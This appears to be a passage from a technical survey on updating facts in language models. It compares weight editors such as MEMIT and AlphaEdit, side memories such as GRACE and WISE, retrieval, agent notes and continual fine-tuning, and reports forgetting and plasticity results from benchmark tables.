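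The formula is more useful when old keys are spread unevenly. Suppose keys have only two dimensions, and λC has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal because the old keys lie mostly along the first direction. Writing at the key (0.6, 0.8) moves the new output 87% of the way to its target. The output for an old key along the first direction shifts by only 8% of the full correction, although that key's cosine with the new key is 0.6. With evenly spread keys, the same amount of learning would shift it by 52%. But the output for an old key along the second direction, where old keys are rare, shifts by 103%. MEMIT thus protects the average old key partly by disturbing the outputs for unusual keys more.

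### Writing only in free directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off. It drops the penalty on disturbing old outputs and requires every edit to lie in the null space of the old keys, which is the set of directions at right angles to every old key. If P is the matrix that projects onto those directions, the method adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. Since Pk = 0 for every old key k, the old outputs do not change, however large the edit is. The earlier calculation did the same for a single old key by writing along the part of k2 at right angles to k1.

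An edit restricted to free directions can change the output for its own key only if part of that key lies in those directions. Let s be the share of the new key's squared length that lies in free directions, and let μ be the weight of a small penalty on the size of the change. The edit then moves the output s/(s + μ) of the way to its target. With μ = 0.01, that is 98% for s = 0.64, but only 50% for s = 0.01.

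This is a particular problem for updated facts because the model already knows the subject. If the subject's key is one of the protected keys, protecting it perfectly would make the edit impossible.

The protection is imperfect in practice. Fang and colleagues estimate the old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 dimensions, and 100,000 varied keys would normally use every direction at least slightly. The researchers therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is below 0.01. Their proof that old outputs stay the same applies only where the eigenvalue is exactly zero, and only to the sampled keys.

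Edits also use up the free directions. When AlphaEdit runs repeatedly, it adds a penalty for disturbing the facts it wrote earlier, which creates a trade-off between keeping old edits and making new ones. If p earlier edits are spread evenly over f free directions, a new edit moves at most 1/(1 + p/f) of the way to its target. This is MEMIT's formula with p/f in place of λ. When there have been as many edits as there are free directions, a new edit moves at most halfway to its target.

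### What the editing scores measure

Most editing papers use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts with deliberately false replacements, and report three scores:

- **Success** (or efficacy) is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- **Paraphrase** (or generalization) is the same comparison for reworded prompts.
- **Neighbouring facts** (or specificity) is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer. After Jordan's move to baseball, for example, the model should still prefer basketball for Kobe Bryant.

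Success and paraphrase measure plasticity, but only on direct questions about updated facts, and they don't measure ripple effects. The new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. The neighbour score measures stability, but only for facts close to the edit. These facts are a demanding test because they have a subject similar to the edited one and the same original answer, and a write to the toy memory was most likely to erase facts with that combination. But the scoring is lenient. If the edited model now answers that Bryant played football, this counts as correct as long as basketball is more probable than baseball.

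Because each score compares two answers, a model with no knowledge of the facts would get about 50%. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in one batch, the success score rose from 15.2% to 98.9% and the paraphrase score from 17.7% to 88.6%. The neighbour score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, losing 29% of its margin above chance.

Many papers combine the three scores, two of which measure learning, into a harmonic mean. MEMIT's combined score was 85.8, compared with 22.4 for the unedited model.

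ZsRE, the other common benchmark, is stricter because the right answer has to be the most probable one. Its stability questions are about random unrelated facts. GPT-J got 27.0% of them right before 10,000 edits and 26.6% afterward. The small drop is encouraging, but most of the questions could not reveal forgetting because GPT-J already answered them incorrectly before the edits.

### What happens as edits accumulate

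When a model is edited every month, each new edit is made on top of earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's neighbour score declined continuously over 2,000 MEMIT edits made one at a time. Editing with MEMIT erased about a third as many earlier edits as editing with ROME.

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to test how editing facts affects a model's other abilities. The researchers applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B and tested eight abilities: reasoning, inference between sentences, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, recognising names and judging sentiment. One method, which alters neurons linked to a fact, brought scores close to zero after a single edit. With ROME, scores fluctuated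 and declined over 10 to 20 edits. As a remedy, the researchers proposed RECT, which keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. These results are now mainly of historical interest because later tests use newer models and thousands of edits.

The size of the edited weights may help explain why models fail after many edits. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) made 1,000 consecutive MEMIT edits to Llama-2 7B and recorded the norm of an edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It rose from 117 to only 122 over the first 100 edits, but reached 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. If the first 100 edits were roughly independent, each had a norm of about 3.5. Another 400 edits of that size could add at most 1,400, even if they all pointed the same way, so later edits must have been much larger, probably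 because the damaged model needed bigger corrections.

Li and Chu also found that discarding 80% of the entries in an update did not hurt 500 edits. Their own method keeps only the strongest directions of each update and makes them sparse. They report that it came close to the best editing scores on Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 XL without greatly reducing general abilities. In *Wasserstein Distance Constraint and Parameter Sparsification for Batched and Iterative Knowledge Editing*, Qiao, Liu and Na likewise found that MEMIT deteriorated rapidly over repeated batches and that dropping about half of each update did no harm.

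AlphaEdit held up better. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models in batches of 100. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
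| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best editor here, but it still damaged some old knowledge. Its neighbour score fell by 22 points, more than half of its lead over chance. MEMIT's failure depends on the model, since it still reached 98.6% success on GPT-J in the same test.

Fang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on sentiment, paraphrase detection, grammar, two kinds of inference and general knowledge (MMLU). The model kept its original scores through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while its scores with the other methods had fallen close to zero by 2,000.

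*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiments, obtained nearly the same editing scores at 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. Each cell gives the score for editing success, followed by the score for neighbouring facts.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% / 66% | 48% / 47% | 48% / 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% / 69% | 49% / 49% | 69% / 53% |
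| GPT-2 XL | 100% / 66% | 49% / 51% | 48% / 52% |
| GPT-J | 100% / 76% | 48% / 51% | 98% / 62% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models are at chance on both scores. The researchers suggest that the edits had filled the free directions, but they did not measure how many were left. GPT-J's recovery after 5,000 more edits is hard to reconcile with that explanation, since further edits should not free any directions. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation, in which case the figures for 5,000 edits are doubtful too.

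Their general tests give better evidence of decline, at least for Llama 3 8B. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after 5,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, its score also dropped sharply on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones. GPT-J declined much less.

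AlphaEdit does not work on every model, either. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8% success and lost only 4 points on neighbouring facts, but Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 3.8B stayed below 50% success. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture are the cause. In Gemma 2, for example, a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer rescales the layer's output, but the formula assumes that this output passes on unchanged.

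*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using up to 10,000 training samples at a time from economics, physics, history and biology. Editing raised accuracy within the edited subject but made models less reliable outside it and on adversarial questions. Changes to broad concepts also spread to related facts that should have stayed the same.

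### Half a million real changes

CounterFact's edits are false statements about unrelated subjects, unlike the changes a model's owner would make. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches, covering February to July 2024. As in TemporalWiki, a "change" can be an old fact that volunteers have only just added. The tests cover the edited questions, rewordings of them, the same questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, questions that combine two edits, and similar facts that should not change.

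The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, far fewer than the 26,790 in the first batch, which covered less than three weeks. WISE, an editor with a separate memory, avoided collapse but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better. A small LoRA adapter of rank 4 learned well for about 100,000 edits, but then its accuracy fell to the original model's level or below. When Thede and colleagues averaged the adapter with its earlier weights after each batch, it learned less at first but stayed more accurate than the original model through all eight batches. Retrieval, which finds stored answers and puts them in the prompt, was the most accurate method on everything except questions that combined two edits. It at most doubled the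 time to answer.

The comparison leaves out AlphaEdit, so it does not settle whether editing can work at this scale. It also measures stability only on facts similar to the edited ones, so it could miss a loss of general ability. Luo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about LoRA, calling it too unstable for continual updates. LoRA's rank may explain some of the disagreement, since Thede and colleagues also found higher ranks unstable, with a complete failure on Mistral.

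One way to avoid stacking edits would be to return to the original weights each month and write all the changes so far in a single batch. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J. But even a single batch can harm the model. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote each of three sets of facts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one batch and then tested the edited model on MMLU. The original model scored 70.3%.

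| Facts written | MEMIT | LoRA | CoRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (ZsRE) | 61.6% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| 2,191 (CounterFact) | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| 3,000 (MQuAKE) | 58.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

MEMIT lowered general-knowledge scores by 9 to 12 points, while LoRA lowered them by at most one. On Qwen-3-4B, MEMIT lowered them by 13 to 17 points. The researchers ran MEMIT from a standard toolkit, and a λ better suited to these models might have reduced the loss.

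### Training the new answer against the old one

CoRSA, the last column of the table, is the researchers' own method for training a LoRA addition. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new answer can leave the old one with a high probability, so CoRSA adds a second loss that falls as the new answer becomes more probable relative to the old one. It also calculates each training step at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours weights at which the loss stays low after a small shift, such as the next update. Where the gradients of the two losses conflict, CoRSA removes the conflicting parts.

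To test repeated updates, Nguyen and colleagues used facts that changed three times, such as the name of a company's chief executive. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on previously taught facts that the later updates did not target.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: learned | Llama-3.1-8B: forgotten | Qwen-3-4B: learned | Qwen-3-4B: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 89.3% | 61.4 points | 82.2% | 67.5 points |
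| LoRA | 97.5% | 55.3 points | 91.6% | 53.4 points |
| CoRSA | 98.0% | 27.5 points | 91.2% | 21.2 points |

CoRSA's reported 27.82% reduction in forgetting relative to LoRA is a difference in percentage points on Llama (55.28 for LoRA and 27.46 for CoRSA), so CoRSA roughly halved the forgetting. The figure covers facts from earlier updates, not what the model learned in its original training. MMLU tests that older knowledge, and LoRA lost little of it, so CoRSA had little loss to prevent.

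CoRSA's advantage is more relevant to updated facts. After a single update, Qwen-3-4B still gave the old answer to 9.8% of reworded CounterFact questions with LoRA and 8.6% with MEMIT, compared with 1.3% with CoRSA. Old answers can also return after the model has apparently lost them. When Llama was trained on a second set of facts, outdated answers to questions from the first set came back in 11.5% of cases with LoRA and 3.7% with CoRSA. CoRSA takes about twice as long to train as LoRA and needs the old answer to every updated fact. A test set built with start and end dates already records these answers.

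## Storing changed facts outside the weights

The methods described so far change the weights or train an addition that acts on every input, so they can disturb facts that have not changed. An owner can instead freeze the model and keep changed facts in a separate store. When the system doesn't use the store, the model gives the same answer as before.

Suppose the system uses the store for a share r of the questions about changed facts and answers a share a of those correctly. It also uses the store for a share f of the questions about unchanged facts, and this makes a share h of those answers wrong. If the base model knew all the unchanged facts and none of the changed ones, then

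P = r · a and S = 1 − f · h

Using the store more readily usually raises both r and f, so deciding when to use it involves the same trade-off.

### Side memories and their routers

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), adds a lookup table to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that enters the layer for an edited question, and the value is a vector trained to produce the new answer. If a later question's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

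A larger radius covers more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. Suppose "Who was prime minister in 2023?" is at distance 1 from the key for "Who is prime minister?", and the rewording "Who leads the British government?" is at distance 2. Any radius large enough to cover the rewording also changes the answer about 2023. The owner can add an entry for the 2023 question, but GRACE then sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, or 0.5, so the rewording needs its own entry.

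WISE, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, stores edits in a trained copy of one feed-forward matrix. Its router calculates how far the copy's output differs from the original's:

score(x) = ‖(W′ − W) k(x)‖

Here W is the original matrix, W′ is the copy, and k(x) is their input vector for question x. The model uses the copy if the score exceeds the lowest score of any edited question. In the toy memory, the 2023 question had a cosine of 0.6 with the edited one, so it would score 60% as high. If any other edited question scored lower than that, the model would use the copy for the 2023 question too. Training therefore includes a loss that raises scores for edited questions and lowers them for unrelated ones.

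Wang and colleagues made 1,000 consecutive edits to Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Edited questions correct | Rewordings correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, in batches | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| WISE without the router loss | 84% | 79% | 72% |

GRACE preserved unrelated answers perfectly but rarely matched a reworded question to its edit. The researchers suspect that the vector at a question's last token represents the question's meaning poorly. WISE did much better on reworded questions. Its router loss lowered the score on edited questions by 7 points and raised it on unrelated ones by 28. But the unrelated questions had nothing to do with the edits, so they were easier to tell apart from the edited ones than the question about 2023 would be.

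### When edits interfere with each other

Edits can still overwrite each other in the side memory when the original weights are frozen. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, tested WISE on its first 50 edits immediately and again after 3,000 edits. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% on those 50 questions and by 33% on rewordings.

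Their own method, KDE, also trains a copy of one matrix, but restricts each edit to directions at right angles to those used by earlier edits. After 1,000 edits, the model answered 95% of edited questions and 86% of rewordings correctly, and 94% of its unrelated answers were unchanged. They also found that learning facts and training the router interfered with each other. After 2,000 edits, leaving out the router loss raised accuracy on edited questions from 70% to 93%, and even raised the score on unrelated questions from 79% to 89%. KDE therefore trains the router only at first, while the model continues to learn facts.

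Protecting earlier edits is the wrong aim when a fact changes again. In the researchers' main example, one edit gives Swan River as the body of water by Smith Mountain Dam, and the next gives Smith River as the answer to a reworded version of the same question. Other methods then answer the original question with "Smithan River", while KDE still answers "Swan River", which the researchers count as a success. If the second edit were a real update, KDE's answer would be outdated.

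GRACE has a related problem when the owner edits exactly the same question twice with different answers. The distance between the two keys is zero, so the published rule sets both radii to zero. Neither entry then applies, and the model returns to its original answer. To avoid this, the owner has to delete the old entry before adding the new one. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) similarly criticizes side memories in general for accumulating knowledge without retiring outdated entries.

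Another option is to store each fact in a separate module, as *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) does. It selects a module by comparing the question's internal vector with stored ones. These vectors come from the frozen part of the model, so later edits don't shift them, and most reworded questions still reached the right module after large-scale editing. But a module for one fact doesn't update the facts that follow from it, a limit Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge in GRACE. Changing the model's answer about the latest American pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last one.

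### Retrieving documents into the prompt

Retrieval stores changed facts as ordinary text. A search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers using both the passages and its weights. Updating a fact only requires replacing a document. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) lists search quality, prompt length and added delay as the main limits.

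WikiBigEdit is still the best comparison of retrieval with weight updates on real changes. Retrieval fell short only on questions that combined two edits. However, the retrieval store held ready-made answers, which are easier to use than whole articles.

Combining facts is difficult mainly because the search has to find all the relevant passages. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested this with conversation histories in which a value changes. In about a dozen of these histories, one session gave the new value and another gave the source or reason for the change. On questions about those dozen, the model was right 29.2% of the time with ordinary retrieval. Labelling the retrieved sessions with their order raised this only to 33.3%. When the researchers supplied the right sessions, the same model was right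 89.6% of the time. Even with so few histories, the gap between ordinary retrieval and supplying the right sessions is too large to be due to chance.

Even when the search succeeds, a passage can contradict what the model learned in training. Li and Goyal found that the model may then keep using the old fact. This conflict doesn't arise when a fact is entirely new, because the model has not learned an earlier answer.

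Retrieved passages can also contradict each other, particularly if the store keeps old articles. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 960 questions with conflicting evidence from different times. Each question came with only two or three statements, and most statements had explicit dates. GPT-5 did best, answering 68.0% correctly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. In separate summarisation tests, the models relied more on passages that came earlier in the prompt. Removing outdated passages from the store is therefore safer than relying on the model to disregard them, although questions about the past still need dated versions.

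Irrelevant or conflicting facts in the prompt can also cause errors in unrelated answers, according to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025). An owner can measure this by asking the questions about unchanged facts with retrieval switched on. A harder test is to plant a false document. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) creates such documents by making the fewest replacements needed for a correct source to support a plausible wrong answer.

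### An agent's own notes

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and many agents keep notes for later use. Saving notes does not change the weights, but only a few notes fit in the prompt at a time. They are also less reliable than published documents because the agent writes them itself, often by summarising what happened.

Ding and Wu compared six memory systems on 56 short histories. They measured plasticity as accuracy on histories where the system should accept a valid change, and stability as accuracy on histories where it should keep an old value despite weak or unreliable evidence of a change.

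| System | Overall | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 28.6% | 54.5% |

The two scores mostly rise together, so some systems are better than others on both. Only A-MEM and Cognee, the best two, show a trade-off. Systems with similar scores can still differ in which values they return. LangMem gave the current value more often than Graphiti (80.4% against 66.1%), while Graphiti gave the previous value more often (96.4% against 67.9%). A model that read the whole history scored 88.8%, so even the best memory system did not improve accuracy when the history fitted in the prompt.

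Systems that compressed their notes more also lost information about where facts came from, which an agent needs to tell a user's correction from a rumour. Mem0 got 27 questions about sources wrong, and in 20 of those cases the retrieved notes no longer contained the source.

New notes can also crowd out old ones. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent learn two tasks in a simulated grid world, first following varied instructions and then finding objects. The agent stored each lesson either separately or bundled with the others from the same attempt.

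| Notes | First task, after learning it | First task, after both | Second task, learned alone | Second task, after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Separate | 75.5% | 65.5% | 32% | 47% |
| Bundled | 65.5% | 65.5% | 46% | 55% |

With separate notes, experience of the first task helped most with the second (15 points), but the agent then lost 10 points on the first because many near-identical notes about searching the grid had displaced the useful ones from the search results. The researchers describe this as a stability-plasticity trade-off. However, the final scores suggest that separate notes simply worked less well overall, since bundled notes did equally well on the first task and better on the second. The agent also ended up worse at both tasks with separate notes than with no notes.

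Other work finds that notes can do harm. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested memory designs on coding, research and reasoning tasks. When later tasks deliberately reused earlier solutions, the designs differed clearly in plasticity. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes lowered performance. *Neuromem* (2026) reports that accuracy typically falls as a store grows and that questions about time are the hardest.

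An agent may also keep using an old note because nothing marks it as expired. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, point out that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence if the search ranks it higher. One remedy is to check notes against the agent's surroundings, as *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) did in a changing environment. The agent's average reward rose from 20.00 to 22.60, and the cost of doing the tasks fell from $1.99 to $1.68.

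### Setting a limit on what an update may break

Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, freeze the model and update everything around it, including its prompts, notes, skills and routing rules. A proposed change takes effect only if it improves results on the current task, passes validity checks and breaks no more than B old test cases, called anchors, that the system currently solves. The limit B controls the trade-off directly. Setting it to zero favours stability, and removing it favours plasticity.

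They tested both settings with Qwen3.5-9B on six kinds of simulated household task. With B at zero, average success at the end was 61.7%, and scores on earlier tasks had fallen an average of 2.6 points from their best. With no limit, the figures were 63.0% and 10.9 points. The difference in final success is only one or two of the 134 test episodes, so the strict limit barely reduced overall success. But success on tasks with two objects was 76.5% with the limit and 100% without it.

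Some forgetting remained at B = 0 because the anchors are only a sample of what the system could do before. The limit was also not clearly better than MemRL, a memory-based baseline that reached 60.7% and lost only 1.8 points.

### Choosing where to put a fact

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A few urgent corrections to predictable questions | A lookup table such as GRACE |
| Many facts that change often | Retrieval |
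| Lasting changes that many answers must draw on | A weight update, with retrieval for the latest facts |
| Facts about one user or workplace | Dated notes that record their sources |

The need to reason with a fact is a reason to update the weights only if retrieval often misses some of the relevant passages. In the test on the 2025 disasters, self-distillation did no better on indirect questions than putting the right article in the prompt.

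Whether retrieval takes less computation than further training depends on how many questions people ask before the facts change again. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads and six for every token it trains on. Training on 6 billion tokens, as in the update by Öncel and colleagues, takes about as much computation as adding a 1,000-token passage to 18 million prompts. With fewer prompts than that, retrieval takes less computation, ignoring the search itself. Side memories add less to each query than retrieved passages do. WISE took about 3% longer with a single side memory, and GRACE took 32% longer on a small T5 model.

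Retrieval and GRACE also make it easy to reverse a single change, because the owner can delete one document or entry. WISE merges its edits into one matrix, so the owner can remove them all together, as with a LoRA adapter, but not one at a time. Deleting an agent's note may not remove the fact if the agent has already copied it into a summary.

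## Keeping a model able to learn over many updates

Updating a model's weights month after month may erase what the model learned from earlier updates and gradually make it less able to learn. Testing the model after a single update doesn't reveal either problem.

### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. Most contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

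One experiment compared training text that repeated the same statement in two fixed formats with text that used 24 varied examples of each fact. The varied examples included rewordings, questions with answers, a scenario that applied the fact, and a contrast with the ordinary rule.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking accepted only the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that just stated the fact. After training on repeated statements of one fact, the model scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because it had mostly learned to recite the fact. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement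 for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. Training on 24 different ways of asking for or restating the fact cut the gap from 27 points to 5, even though none of them showed the fact in use.

After the twentieth fact, the researchers returned to the first nineteen:

| Training used for every fact | Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts |
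|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation, on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation, on the student's own answers (forward KL) | 27% |
| Distillation, on the student's own answers (reverse KL) | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

In the three distillation rows, the teacher was a copy of the current model with the fact in its prompt. On-policy training helped, as it had in earlier work, but plain fine-tuning on varied examples did better still. Shenfeld and colleagues found the reverse with their questions about natural disasters. One possible reason is that the teacher here saw only the fact and no worked answer. Another is that each teacher had already been through all the earlier updates, so it could pass on the damage they caused.

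A test after the first fact partly predicted how much a model would retain after the twentieth. O'Neill and colleagues compared 15 combinations of training text, training method, and LoRA or full fine-tuning. When the gap between a model's ability to recite a fact and its ability to use it was wider after one update, the model tended to retain less after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68).

### Why the later facts matter more

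The researchers tested whether retention of a fact depends on how it was taught or on the training that followed. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the training text separately for the first fact and the later ten. They repeated this for 24 starting facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the starting fact after the ten later facts had been taught.

| Starting fact taught with | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
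|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Doing the same for the starting fact changed retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Protecting a fact therefore depends on how every later update is made, and teaching the fact itself with better examples doesn't help.

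The size of the updates may explain part of this, because steps on the same sentence add up while steps on different sentences partly cancel. O'Neill and colleagues report that 24 steps on a repeated statement changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, but they did not control for this difference. Lowering the learning rate for repeated statements until the total weight change matched would show how much of the 37.6 points comes from variety itself. Varied examples are the better choice either way, because they taught each fact better and changed the weights less.

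The researchers also tried to keep successive updates apart with O-LoRA, an existing method that penalises a new LoRA addition for using the same input directions as earlier ones. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear improvement. There was hardly any overlap to remove. Also, in the toy memory, the damage depends on how much an update overlaps with the keys of old questions, while the penalty measures only the overlap between updates. Earlier additions stayed frozen in these runs, but the model retained about as much as when the researchers merged each addition into the weights (45.6%), so freezing old parameters is evidently not enough when new ones add to their output.

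### What remains of a forgotten fact

A model that fails every question about a fact may still hold some trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log probability of one sentence stating each fact, scaled so that 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after the fact was taught. Among facts taught by repetition, there were 54 cases in which the final model answered no question correctly, but the median scaled value in those cases was still 0.69.

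Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have answered every question of this kind with something recent, much as the rank-1 adapters of Pletenev and colleagues kept answering "Alençon". The trace is only weak evidence that the old fact is recoverable, because later training on similar odd statements might raise the probability of all such sentences, and nobody extracted the lost answers from the model.

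Even the better training text seriously damaged other abilities. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples lowered its accuracy on 100 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and answer formats from 81.0% to 62.3%, and its accuracy at using an unfamiliar fact supplied in its prompt from 83.3% to 73.9%. The training method probably caused more of this loss than the number of facts did, because Öncel and colleagues trained on billions of tokens and saw average benchmark scores move by no more than a point. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one example at a time, at a fairly high learning rate, without replay.

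### When replay works but new learning shrinks

Replay can keep a long series of updates from erasing each other. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) tested replay in models released in 4-bit form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. They let training move each weight only within the range of values that round to its released level, so rounding the updated model gives back the released file exactly. An owner can then withdraw an update by subtracting it.

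They taught six tasks in sequence to a model with 8 billion weights, replaying a sample of the earlier tasks each time. After every second task they rounded the weights again, which produced a new file and restored room for further changes. The table shows two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the first task when new | 0.761 | 0.818 |
| Recall of the last task when new | 0.376 | 0.447 |
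| Least retained of any earlier task, as a share of what it first learned | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Sum of the six scores when each task was new | 3.483 | 3.707 |
| Sum of the six scores at the end | 3.539 | 3.750 |

Both runs look excellent on the measures of forgetting described earlier. Backward transfer is even slightly positive, because replay sometimes taught the model more of an old task than it had first learned. But the amount the model learned from a new task fell by about half, which an owner who monitored only old tasks would miss.

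Dropping replay does not solve the problem. In a matched comparison on a smaller model, it lowered the summed score from 2.117 to 0.878.

Several things could have reduced new learning. Each update uses up some of the room inside the rounding ranges, although the fresh rounding should have restored it. Replaying more and more old tasks may also have competed with the new material, and the later tasks may have been harder.

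Replaying the taught tasks did not protect what the model knew before the first one. Over the series, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general benchmarks and by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The HellaSwag score had already fallen by 8.2 points after the first task. Rounding the weights again lowered scores less, by an average of 0.8 points each time across five measured cases.

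### Loss of plasticity

A better test of whether a model is getting harder to teach is to give it the same new task at different points in its training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used this test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* to measure loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. They trace the discovery of this decline to work published in 2000. They say Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024, using tasks based on images of handwritten digits, that networks tend to lose plasticity after extended training on changing data and that smaller networks lose it sooner. Most of the other evidence also came from images, artificial text or very small networks.

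Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens to vectors. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the main model.

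At first, reading other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest deteriorated from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-weight model held out until the seventh. The researchers fitted a power law to the point where the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token rounds and P is the number of weights. Doubling the number of weights delays the decline by a factor of 2^0.8269, or about 1.8. The formula gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

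At one such round a month, a billion-weight model would take 30 years to reach 360 rounds, but its original training also counts toward the limit. Llama-3.2-1B, which learned so little from its update in the experiments of Öncel and colleagues, had been trained on about four times as many tokens per weight as the formula's limit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the formula extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested, and the measured decline was small enough that differences between languages often hid it. The formula also concerns the ability to learn a language, which may decline differently from the ability to learn facts.

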